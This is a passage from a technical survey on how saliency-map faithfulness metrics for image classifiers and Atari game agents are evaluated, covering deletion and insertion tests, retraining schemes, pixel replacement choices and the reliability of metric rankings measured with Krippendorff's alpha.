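The problem affects some maps more than others. When a map's high scores are scattered, deleting those pixels leaves isolated holes in the image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a map of random noise to a deletion test to show that such holes lower the output by themselves. In our game frame, blackening the whole enemy gives a picture that could come up in normal play, but blackening every third pixel of the player's ship does not.

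Insertion relies more than deletion on images unfamiliar to the network, because it starts from a blank or blurred image. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings barely changed across 11 replacements, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it. Their explanation is that insertion mainly rewards whichever map gets the network back to familiar images fastest. They also found that existing replacements that removed more information produced stranger images, and that filling the gaps with a generative model did not avoid this trade-off. They propose optimising a replacement image so that it activates none of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but requires a new image for every network tested.

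### Other choices in the implementation

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested how much someone could change a ranking by choosing among settings that published papers already use. They compared LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, using three step sizes, three replacements for the removed pixels, and maps with or without normalization. On handwritten digits, the gradient had the best (lowest) deletion area when uniform noise replaced the pixels, at 20.23 against 25.19 for LRP. With blurring, LRP was best, at 19.31 against 22.96 for the gradient. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods ranked first under some settings. On ImageNet, however, the gradient stayed ahead even in the settings chosen to favour its rivals.

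These are the main choices apart from the replacement itself:

- Pixels or patches. Patches avoid isolated holes, but their size interacts with the replacement. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that mean colours disturb a classifier less when patches are large, while inpainting, which fills a gap using the surrounding image, works better when they are small.
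- Step size. An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 positions, so removing 84 at a time takes 84 runs of the network, and removing one at a time takes 7,056. Very small steps can also trigger adversarial effects, in which a tiny change to the input causes a large change in the output. Large steps give a coarse curve that makes methods hard to separate.
- How far the curve runs. A curve that continues until nothing is left spends half its length on images with most of their pixels gone. Some researchers stop when the network's decision changes, but then different maps get curves of different lengths.
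- Which output the curve tracks. Besides choosing between Q-value and advantage, a researcher must decide whether to follow the originally chosen action or whichever action now has the largest Q-value. The largest Q-value can rise during deletion if clutter makes another action look attractive.
- Normalization of the output. Suppose Method A lowers the Q-value from 50 to 45 on one frame and leaves it at 2 on another, while Method B lowers them to 47 and 1. A has the larger average fall, 2.5 against 2. As a percentage of the starting value, B has the larger fall, 28% against 5%.
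- Normalization of the map. Multiplying all scores by a positive number leaves their order alone, but taking absolute values can change it. Metrics that use the scores themselves are more sensitive. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a metric for language models that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A map with higher average scores keeps more words and can score better for that reason alone. Their correction rescales every map to keep the same expected share of words.
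- Different replacements for deletion and insertion. If deletion turns pixels black but insertion starts from a blurred image, the two metrics may disagree because of the replacement and not the direction of the test.
- One frame or all four. Blackening a ball only in the newest of a DQN's four frames makes it vanish in mid-flight, while the three older frames still show where it was heading.

### A breast-MRI classifier under four kinds of removal

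Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) compared removal strategies on a network that classifies breast-MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. The researchers trained it on 792 scans and tested the saliency methods on 116 others.

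They evaluated seven methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the attention weights, so they give the same map for every class. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients, while Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with the network's internal activity. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, using four removal methods. Three replaced the patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The black and white values were well outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patches from the attention computation and therefore needs no replacement value.

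The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better), with 95% confidence intervals, for a random order and the five methods that explain a particular class. GMAR appears in two versions.

| Method | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 [0.348, 0.363] | 0.476 [0.438, 0.514] | 0.409 [0.383, 0.435] | 0.512 [0.479, 0.546] |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 [0.346, 0.358] | 0.377 [0.362, 0.391] | 0.373 [0.358, 0.389] | 0.412 [0.394, 0.430] |
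| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 [0.340, 0.353] | 0.327 [0.311, 0.342] | 0.342 [0.327, 0.357] | 0.336 [0.318, 0.355] |
| GMAR-L1 | 0.355 [0.347, 0.362] | 0.376 [0.361, 0.392] | 0.369 [0.353, 0.385] | 0.412 [0.394, 0.430] |
| GMAR-L2 | 0.355 [0.347, 0.362] | 0.376 [0.361, 0.391] | 0.369 [0.353, 0.385] | 0.412 [0.393, 0.430] |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 [0.338, 0.356] | 0.323 [0.304, 0.342] | 0.332 [0.314, 0.350] | 0.336 [0.314, 0.358] |
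| HiResCAM | 0.358 [0.351, 0.366] | 0.388 [0.366, 0.410] | 0.383 [0.362, 0.403] | 0.417 [0.390, 0.444] |

Under black masking, a random order ties with GMAR and beats HiResCAM, though all the intervals overlap. The three class probabilities sum to 1, so a network that gave the same answer to every scan would average about 0.33 across the classes. Black patches seem to bring the network close to giving the same answer to every scan early on, whatever the order of removal. Under attention masking, the random order scores 0.512, and every method beats it by at least 0.095.

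Poolpol and colleagues write that methods perform much like random masking under fixed-intensity replacement, but their table shows this only for black patches. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout clearly outperform random masking with white patches, and all methods do with minimum-intensity patches.

Their claim that rankings depend strongly on the removal strategy is also stronger than the table supports. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two methods in every column, never more than 0.010 apart, and HiResCAM is always the lowest of the five. If we count GMAR once, the rank correlation between any two columns is at least 0.8. The choice of replacement mostly affected whether the test could distinguish good maps from random ones.

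Other choices changed the order more. With attention masking, HiResCAM ranked third on insertion, and Grad-SAM and GMAR were no longer clearly better than random. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, to compare it fairly with the methods that ignore class, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and it fell from joint first to behind both attention-only methods.

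The study covers one task and one network, whose accuracy is only 0.57. Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should be as faithful to a weak model as to a strong one. This is right in principle, but the deletion curve has less room to fall when the network is unsure, which makes methods harder to separate. The results are also inconsistent. A second table gives GMAR 0.445 and 0.447 under attention masking, not 0.412, and these higher scores would put it behind HiResCAM. Attention masking also needs a transformer, and the convolutional DQN has no attention to mask, so anyone testing it still has to choose a replacement for the removed pixels.

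### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues avoid testing a network on unfamiliar inputs by retraining it on images with pixels removed. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are removed, the better the saliency method is judged to be.

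*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* tests its method, ROAR (remove and retrain), on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. The worst possible ranking puts those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under this ranking, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left. On three sets of photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better under ROAR than a random order.

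Retraining takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. The score also measures the new networks rather than the one being explained. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only the first, removing that pixel may not reduce a new network's accuracy, because the new network can learn to use the second. Retraining a game-playing agent adds another difficulty, since the new agent will play differently and encounter different frames.

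ROAR also favours smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), blurring saliency maps before scoring them improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it could make a noisy map's ordering more accurate, so this result alone doesn't prove that ROAR is at fault. The paper's random controls are stronger evidence, because their masks contain no information about the network. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%.

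### Filling the gaps less visibly

Retraining creates a further problem, because the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good map highlights will remove the object, but a retrained network can still use the position of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained networks on the masks alone, with no pixel values, and reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full images.

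Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting direct neighbours 1/6 each and diagonal ones 1/12 each, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. ROAD does not retrain the network.

Rong and colleagues compared eight saliency methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. The table shows the rank correlation between two rankings of these methods, one from removing the most relevant pixels first and the other from removing the least relevant first. It also shows the time needed to evaluate one method.

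| Procedure | Replacement | Rank correlation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | Mean colour | 0.01 | 18 s |
| Retraining (ROAR) | Mean colour | −0.01 | 3,903 s |
| Retraining | Weighted neighbours | 0.61 | 4,686 s |
| No retraining (ROAD) | Weighted neighbours | 0.58 | 33 s |

Retraining did not improve consistency between the two removal orders. Nearly all the improvement came from the better replacement for removed pixels, which took under 1% of ROAR's running time. This replacement also made retraining largely redundant. Compared with using the mean colour, it raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other.

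But a correlation of 0.58 still leaves plenty of disagreement, and a more consistent ranking can still be wrong. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, so ROAD, like ROAR, gives smooth maps better scores. Game frames add another problem, because averaging the neighbouring pixels restores a bright enemy when only its middle has been removed.

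### Forty removal strategies and a combined score

Blücher and colleagues tested a wider range of replacements on 100 ImageNet photographs. Their 40 setups combined five replacements, from the mean colour to inpainting by a diffusion model (a type of image generator), with four patch counts and two networks. Across these setups, removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings of the same methods, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, Integrated Gradients ranked first when the gaps were filled with patches from other photographs and last when they were filled by the diffusion model.

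Their explanation starts from R, the area under the curve for a random removal order. The ideal most-relevant-first curve drops to 0 at once, so a map can beat random by at most R. The ideal least-relevant-first curve stays at 1, so a map can beat random by at most 1 − R on that test. If the replacement quickly ruins the output whatever the order, R is small and the most-relevant-first test has little room to distinguish between maps. This fits the near-tie under black masking in the MRI study. The choice of replacement affected R most, with a spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for patch shape.

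When R was high, the most-relevant-first rankings agreed with each other. The diffusion model gave the highest R, but it is expensive to run, and a researcher working on Atari would probably have to train one on game frames first. The cheaper remedy is to subtract one area from the other:

SRG = (area, least relevant first) − (area, most relevant first)

SRG stands for symmetric relevance gain. R cancels out, and a random map scores 0 on average. In the four-pixel image from the first section, SRG is 0.550 − 0.325 = 0.225 for Map 1 and 0.450 − 0.300 = 0.150 for Map 2. Map 1 therefore ranks higher, but only because SRG gives equal weight to two tests that rank the maps in opposite orders.

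SRG cut the number of different rankings across the 40 setups to 7, and the remaining differences involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. SRG needs only one extra curve per map. The original figures of 17 and 23 may overstate the problem somewhat, because the setups include two networks and a method could really be more faithful to one than to the other.

Under SRG, a method still has an advantage when it replaces pixels the same way the metric does. When the metric used simple inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 if computed with the same inpainting and 0.40 if computed with mean colours. Both scores beat the best method of any other type, LRP at 0.35, so the mismatch did not decide the winner. But a gap of 0.07 could change the ranking of perturbation methods whose scores are closer together.

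Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG test with more methods and more replacements, and found that rankings still depended on the replacement. SRG is an improvement that takes little extra work, but a ranking based on it still needs checking with more than one replacement.

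## Testing whether a metric ranks methods the same way on every input

The rankings in the previous section were averages over many images, and the order may be reversed on some of them. Tomsett and colleagues used methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, to measure how much a metric's ranking of saliency methods changes from one image to the next.

### Images as raters

In a psychological assessment, several raters may give the same person a battery of tests. Tomsett and colleagues treat the network as the person, each saliency method as one of the tests and each input image as a rater, with the faithfulness metric supplying the scores. They call the analogy imperfect, but it gives them three kinds of reliability to check:

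- Inter-rater reliability is high if a metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order on every image.
- Inter-method reliability is high if a metric's scores for different saliency methods rise and fall together from image to image.
- Internal consistency is high if different metrics give similar scores to maps from the same saliency method.

Only inter-rater reliability measures whether the methods keep the same order from image to image. Suppose methods A and B get AOPC scores of 0.80 and 0.81 on one image, and 0.41 and 0.40 on another. Both scores fall by about half, so inter-method reliability is high, but the ranking has flipped.

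A reliable metric can still be invalid, just as bathroom scales can consistently show two kilos too much. Tomsett and colleagues hold that an unreliable metric cannot be valid, but this is less obvious when the raters are images.

### Krippendorff's alpha on a small table

The usual statistic for inter-rater reliability is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give about 0. Suppose a metric ranks three saliency methods on four inputs:

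| Input | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Dₒ is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two inputs, taken over every pair of inputs for each method. Method A has ranks 1, 1, 1 and 2, so three of its six pairs differ by one place and its squared differences add up to 3. They add up to 8 for Method B and 3 for Method C. The total is 14 over 18 pairs, so Dₒ = 0.778. Dₑ is the average squared difference over every pair of the 12 ranks, regardless of which method each rank belongs to. These squared differences add up to 96 over 66 pairs, so Dₑ = 1.455 and α = 1 − 0.778/1.455 = 0.465.

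*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes Krippendorff's distance for ranked data, which counts how many ratings lie between two ranks. Because every rank occurs equally often here, this distance gives the same α as squared differences. For complete rankings without ties, α is also close to the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two inputs (0.417 in this table), and with thousands of inputs the two are practically equal.

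According to Tomsett and colleagues, researchers often treat an α below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* gives similar conventions, with an α above 0.667 for tentative conclusions and above 0.80 for strong ones.

The value of α also depends on which methods are compared. Adding a fourth method that comes last on every input raises α from 0.465 to 0.78, even though A, B and C still rank the same relative to each other on each input. A benchmark can therefore look much more reliable just because it includes one very poor method.

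### Four saliency methods and an edge detector

Tomsett and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The network classified 86% of the test images correctly. They then scored the saliency maps that four methods produced for all 10,000 test images: the size of the gradient (which they call sensitivity), Gradient × Input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output backward through the network and gives only positive scores. As a baseline, they added an edge detector that does not use the network.

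They scored the maps with AOPC, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one at a time, and with the correlation metric, computed on 100 randomly chosen pixels. They ran each test twice, once replacing the removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour and once with random colours, because the choice of replacement alone can change a ranking. The table gives α for the resulting rankings.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
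|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

All the values are well below 0.65. The highest, 0.48, is about the same as in the small table above, where half of the inputs gave a different order from the other half. It falls to 0.37 without the edge detector, which raised the value as our hopeless fourth method did, because its rank was more predictable than those of the real methods. Nobody needs a metric to choose between a saliency method and an edge detector, so only the two right-hand columns matter.

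The 99.9% confidence intervals extend no more than about 0.02 either way, so too small a sample can't explain the low values. They are partly due to the small number of pixels removed. Removing 100 pixels instead of 20 raised α in every column, and 100 pixels is still only a tenth of the image. Random colours lowered α when the most relevant pixels were removed first, perhaps because the colours add noise. They raised it when the least relevant pixels were removed first, and Tomsett and colleagues could not fully explain this increase.

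Inter-method reliability, the average correlation between two methods' scores across images, was higher for some metrics. Without the edge detector, it was 0.47 to 0.67 for most-relevant-first AOPC, but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the correlation metric. The AOPC figures mean that most methods tend to score well or badly on the same images, which doesn't help anyone choose a method.

### Agreement between the metrics

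To test internal consistency, Tomsett and colleagues correlated each saliency method's scores on two metrics across all the images. A low AOPC is good when the least relevant pixels are perturbed first, so two metrics that agree should correlate negatively when a low score is good on one and a high score is good on the other. The second column of the table gives the sign expected if the metrics agree.

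| Pair of metrics | Sign if they agree | Sensitivity | Gradient × Input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation metric and most-relevant-first AOPC | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Correlation metric and least-relevant-first AOPC | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, the two removal orders | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
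| Most-relevant-first AOPC, the two replacements | + | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The negative values in the second row have the right sign but are weak, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as further evidence that the metrics measure different things. The serious conflict is in the third row, and it is worst for DeepSHAP, whose maps tended to score well with one removal order on the same images where they scored badly with the other. This is probably because the network's output falls more easily on some images than on others, whichever pixels are removed. Frog photographs, for example, scored better than other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worse when the least relevant were removed first.

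These correlations are calculated across images, so they don't show directly whether two metrics rank the saliency methods in the same order. Later benchmarks compare the ranks themselves. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports the average and standard deviation of each method's ranks over many metrics, and criticises earlier benchmarks for hiding disagreement between metrics by averaging. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 methods with 17 metrics on networks that read scanned documents. It found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness metrics, but judged two metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity, unreliable. It summed each method's scores over whole words and image patches before comparing them, which may have removed some of the disagreement that single pixels produce. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall,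 but this result needs some caution because Occlusion removes parts of the input, as many faithfulness metrics do.

Even valid metrics can rank two methods in opposite orders if they define faithfulness differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls this rank non-equivalence.

### Why the two removal orders gave opposite rankings

On average over all 10,000 images, the two removal orders ranked the saliency methods in opposite ways. With the most relevant pixels removed first, Gradient × Input scored best when mean colours replaced the pixels, and DeepSHAP scored best when random colours did. With the least relevant removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, DeepSHAP was third and Gradient × Input was last with either replacement. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so a test in which it beats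 every method that does is measuring something other than faithfulness.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky. Painting over those areas removes little that the network needs, so the maps do well when the least relevant pixels are replaced first. Second, replacing the most relevant pixels first means painting over edges. Giving every pixel along an edge the same mean colour changes only the contrast and leaves the shape visible, so the output falls less than it should and the maps do badly. Random colours break up edges more thoroughly, and both methods' most-relevant-first scores improved with them.

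The other reason involves negative scores, which mark evidence against the network's answer. Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP produce them, and the test ranked the most negative pixels as the least relevant, below pixels with scores near zero. Removing evidence against an answer should raise the network's confidence in it. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images, so its output could barely rise but could easily fall. On these images, the test penalised Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP for pixels they may have labelled correctly. When Tomsett and colleagues looked only at the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less, both methods beat a random order.

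This second problem should be smaller for a game-playing agent if the test tracks its Q-value directly, because a Q-value isn't capped at 1. The problem could return if the test tracks a softmax share, as SARFA does when it computes its maps. In either case, benchmark designers have to state whether "least relevant" means most negative or closest to zero.

### A precise average and an unpredictable order

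Tomsett and colleagues found that each method's average AOPC had a very narrow confidence interval, even though scores on individual images varied widely. This can happen when the average is taken over many images. Suppose method A's score exceeds method B's by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images. Over 10,000 images, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.016 to 0.024 and A is clearly ahead on average. But if the differences are normally distributed, A beats B on only 54% of the images, so using the average to predict the winner on a new image is little better than guessing.

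The same pattern appears in published comparisons. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the difference between XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, and LIME, but an effect size of only 0.039. A tiny p-value shows that the average difference is very unlikely to be zero, but it can occur even if the method that is worse on average does better on a large share of images.

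Psychometrics has a formula, known as Spearman–Brown, for how reliability grows with averaging. If the rankings from two single images have an average correlation of r, then the average ranks over k images have a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is roughly the correlation one should expect with the average ranks from another k images. Since α is nearly equal to r for large samples, we can apply the formula to the lowest and highest values that Tomsett and colleagues found without the edge detector.

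| Images averaged | Reliability if α = 0.04 | Reliability if α = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |

Even the correlation metric, which orders the methods almost at random on any one image, would give nearly the same average ranking on a new set of 10,000 images. Frames from one game are much more alike than separate photographs are, so an average over 10,000 frames is less stable than it appears from the table.

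Some fields report both the reliability of a single rater and the reliability of the average of all raters, as *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does for human raters. The two can differ widely. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers had an α of 0.44, while the coefficient for their averaged ratings exceeded 0.9 on some questions. The paper attributes the gap to some reviewers being stricter than others, but averaging would raise the second coefficient even if all reviewers were equally strict. Rankings remove differences in strictness, leaving only the effect of averaging.

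Whether the average ranking is enough depends on the decision. A developer choosing one saliency method for a monitoring tool, who will look at thousands of its maps, can use the average. But Tomsett and colleagues point out that published metrics assess the method, while people who act on individual outputs care about the individual map. Someone investigating why an agent crashed in one frame needs to know how the methods rank on that frame, and an average ranking with an α of 0.37 is a poor guide to that. The investigator could instead score every method's map on that frame, provided the metric can be trusted on a single input.

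### What a low alpha can mean

The main objection to this use of α is that the best method may really differ from one input to another. Human raters in a psychological study assess the same person, so if they disagree, at least some of them are wrong, whereas two images are different problems for the network. In the four-pixel example, darkening pixel D reversed the deletion ranking, and the reversal was correct because C no longer had any effect. Han and colleagues proved that no method approximates a network well under every kind of alteration. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), which computes an optimised mix of several methods' maps, concludes that no single method seems able to explain every prediction faithfully. If that is right, a perfectly valid metric would have a low α, so the rule that a valid metric must be reliable does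 not apply to this kind of reliability.

The statistic can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a metric ranks three methods A, B, C on half of 10,000 images and C, B, A on the other half. The disagreement is completely systematic, since a user who knew which half an image belonged to could predict its ranking every time. But α is about 0, the same as for random rankings. With this many images, α cannot fall noticeably below 0, even though negative values are often described as a sign of systematic disagreement.

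Scoring the same image twice could help separate noise from real differences. Tomsett and colleagues did not measure this test-retest reliability because their network and saliency methods are deterministic. However, they replaced pixels with random colours, and a second draw of colours would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise. Replacing pixels with the mean colour involves no randomness, so a test could instead change something that shouldn't matter, such as removing pixels two at a time, and check whether the ranking of methods on each image stays the same. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) includes a test-retest check for metrics that score explanations made of concepts rather than pixels.

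Near-ties can also lower α even when the metric is sound. Suppose three of four methods are equally good and the fourth always comes last. A flawless metric would put the three in a random order on each image, and α would be about 0.6, below the usual minimum. This probably contributed to the low values on CIFAR-10, where sensitivity and deep Taylor decomposition had indistinguishable average scores when pixels were replaced with mean colours, most relevant first. Reporting how often each pair of methods changes order, and by what margin, would show whether the instability comes from ties.

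The experiment also covers only one small network, one dataset and four saliency methods. Tomsett and colleagues say it shows that these metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Later papers sometimes state the result more broadly. For example, Sarpong and Commey cite it for the claim that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another. Their advice to use several metrics and report where they disagree is sensible even without that claim.

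### Larger networks and video

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) repeated the α test with a much larger network, ResNet-50, on five datasets. It ranked 12 saliency methods with eight metrics, using 100 to 200 images per dataset. On photographs of cars, α ranged from 0.07, for a metric that hides the regions a map marks as important, to 0.61, for one that hides everything else.

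Both metrics used the same images, network and 12 methods, so real differences in which method suits which image can't fully explain this spread. The choice of metric also matters a great deal. But the second metric's 0.61 isn't necessarily the better result. A map that marks most of the picture as important leaves most of it visible under that metric, so the metric could rank methods consistently just by rewarding large maps.

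Gomez and Mouchère suspected that α is low because networks respond erratically to half-hidden images, so they included such images in training and added an objective that discourages overconfidence. Average α across metrics and datasets rose by 0.07. On the cars, the lowest value rose from 0.07 to 0.36, but another fell from 0.61 to 0.50. When they compared four perturbation methods by deletion on bird photographs, RISE ranked first on about 60% of images before the change and more than 80% after it.

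However, a higher α did not always reduce the number of test images a benchmark needs. For the perturbation methods, the new training raised α by 0.11, but the estimated share of test images needed for a 95% chance of finding the same winner as on the full set rose from 70% to 76%. The procedure also changes the network, so the resulting ranking applies to the retrained network and can't help someone who has to explain an agent already in use.

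Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, chose their metric using two axioms: a map from a reasonable method should beat a random map, and a metric should rank the methods in the same order on every video. Their reliability score is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two videos, so it is nearly the same as α, but it gives more weight to videos on which more methods beat a random map. They tested five saliency methods with two kinds of video-classification network and three datasets.

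Deletion was far less reliable than insertion. In one comparison, it gave random maps a better average score than Grad-CAM, although the videos with randomly scattered holes were easier for a person to recognise. Li and colleagues concluded that scattered holes disrupt the network's predictions, and they dropped deletion from the rest of the paper.

The result was the opposite on CIFAR-10 with mean colours, where most-relevant-first removal, which corresponds to deletion, had the higher α. The two experiments aren't equivalent, because Tomsett and colleagues removed only a tenth of the pixels while Li and colleagues measured the full curve. Still, neither direction is always more consistent. Insertion may also be consistent for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Li and colleagues, whose own new method is designed to produce smooth maps, noticed that such maps scored well on insertion, and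 suggest that restoring connected regions makes the network respond sooner. If that happens on most videos, the ranking will be stable whether or not the smooth maps are more faithful.

### Mosaics of photographs

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the α test to metrics that don't remove any part of the image. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from a target class such as "tabby cat", and computed a saliency map for that class. If the network can tell the classes apart, positive scores should fall on the two target photographs and negative scores on the others. Precision is the share of all positive saliency that falls on the target photographs. Sensitivity (here a metric, not a saliency method) is the share of the saliency on the target photographs that is positive.

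The experiments used two networks, ResNet50 and the smaller VGG11, and three sets of mosaics: cats with sports cars, two similar breeds of mountain dog, and 10,000 mosaics from all ImageNet classes. The table shows α for the four saliency methods that give both positive and negative scores.

| Mosaics | Precision, ResNet50 | Precision, VGG11 | Sensitivity, ResNet50 | Sensitivity, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
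| Cats and cars | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mountain dogs | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Most of these values are well above those on CIFAR-10, so α need not be low even when the inputs are as varied as photographs. Fresz and colleagues conclude that their metrics are reliable in most cases, which is fair for ResNet50. For VGG11 on the ImageNet mosaics, however, only two of their seven metrics have an α above 0.65, and those two, the false-positive rate and specificity, count as one because they always add up to 1. LIME had the best average precision for ResNet50 but only the fifth best for VGG11, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another, even if it is stable from image to image.

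The highest α in the study, 0.98, comes from the mosaics of two similar dog breeds, where the test is least informative. The researchers expected the networks to have trouble telling the breeds apart, and precision was low. Sensitivity depends only on how much of a map's saliency on the target photographs is positive, so a map that gave every pixel in the mosaic the same positive score would get a perfect 1. One of the four methods, B-cos, produces hardly any negative scores, and Fresz and colleagues report that the tilt towards positive scores was strongest when the classes were hard to tell apart. The near-perfect agreement between mosaics therefore probably reflects how often each method produces negative scores, a fixed property of the method that has little to do with whether its maps are faithful.

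## Auditing the benchmark of perturbation methods on four Atari games

The reliability tests in the previous section used image and video classifiers. The main published ranking for game-playing agents comes from Huber and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work that computed and compared the faithfulness of different saliency methods on such agents. They report a mean and standard deviation for every score, which is enough to check most of their conclusions.

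### Four agents and four versions of one test

Huber and colleagues trained one DQN on each of four games (Ms. Pac-Man, which they call Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders). DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly. For each agent they used 1,000 states, each a four-frame input. They compared Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity, SARFA, RISE and LIME. LIME needs an algorithm to divide the image into superpixels, and they tried three (Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC), so their main table has seven columns for methods, plus an eighth for maps of random numbers.

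The insertion test restores 84 of the 7,056 positions at a time and tracks the network's output for the action the map is meant to explain.

The benchmark used four versions of the test, which replaced pixels with either black or random shades and tracked either the Q-value or the advantage. In the maze game from the first section, a map that ranks the fruit as most important would score well when the test tracks the Q-value and badly when it tracks the advantage, even though neither the map nor the test is at fault.

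Huber and colleagues treat the Q-value version as a test of whether a map explains the agent's estimate of the state's value. In the original state, the chosen action's Q-value equals that estimate if the agent always takes the action with the largest Q-value. In a partially restored state, another action may have a larger Q-value, and the curve then understates the agent's estimate.

The researchers who ran the benchmark left out deletion because they felt it was too similar to the way perturbation methods build their maps. *EvalAttAI* (2023), a study of image classifiers, describes insertion and deletion as giving contradictory results and treats this as a sign that they may not measure the same thing. A ranking from insertion alone might therefore not hold under deletion.

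### Choosing a normalization by its spread

On Pac-Man, some states had Q-values around 1 and others around 50. To stop the large Q-values from dominating the average, Huber and colleagues tried three methods of scaling the curves on 28 variants of Occlusion Sensitivity. They kept the method that gave the smallest standard deviation. The table lists the lowest and highest standard deviation among the 28 variants.

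| Scaling of the curve | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 to 10.17 | 0.84 to 1.42 |
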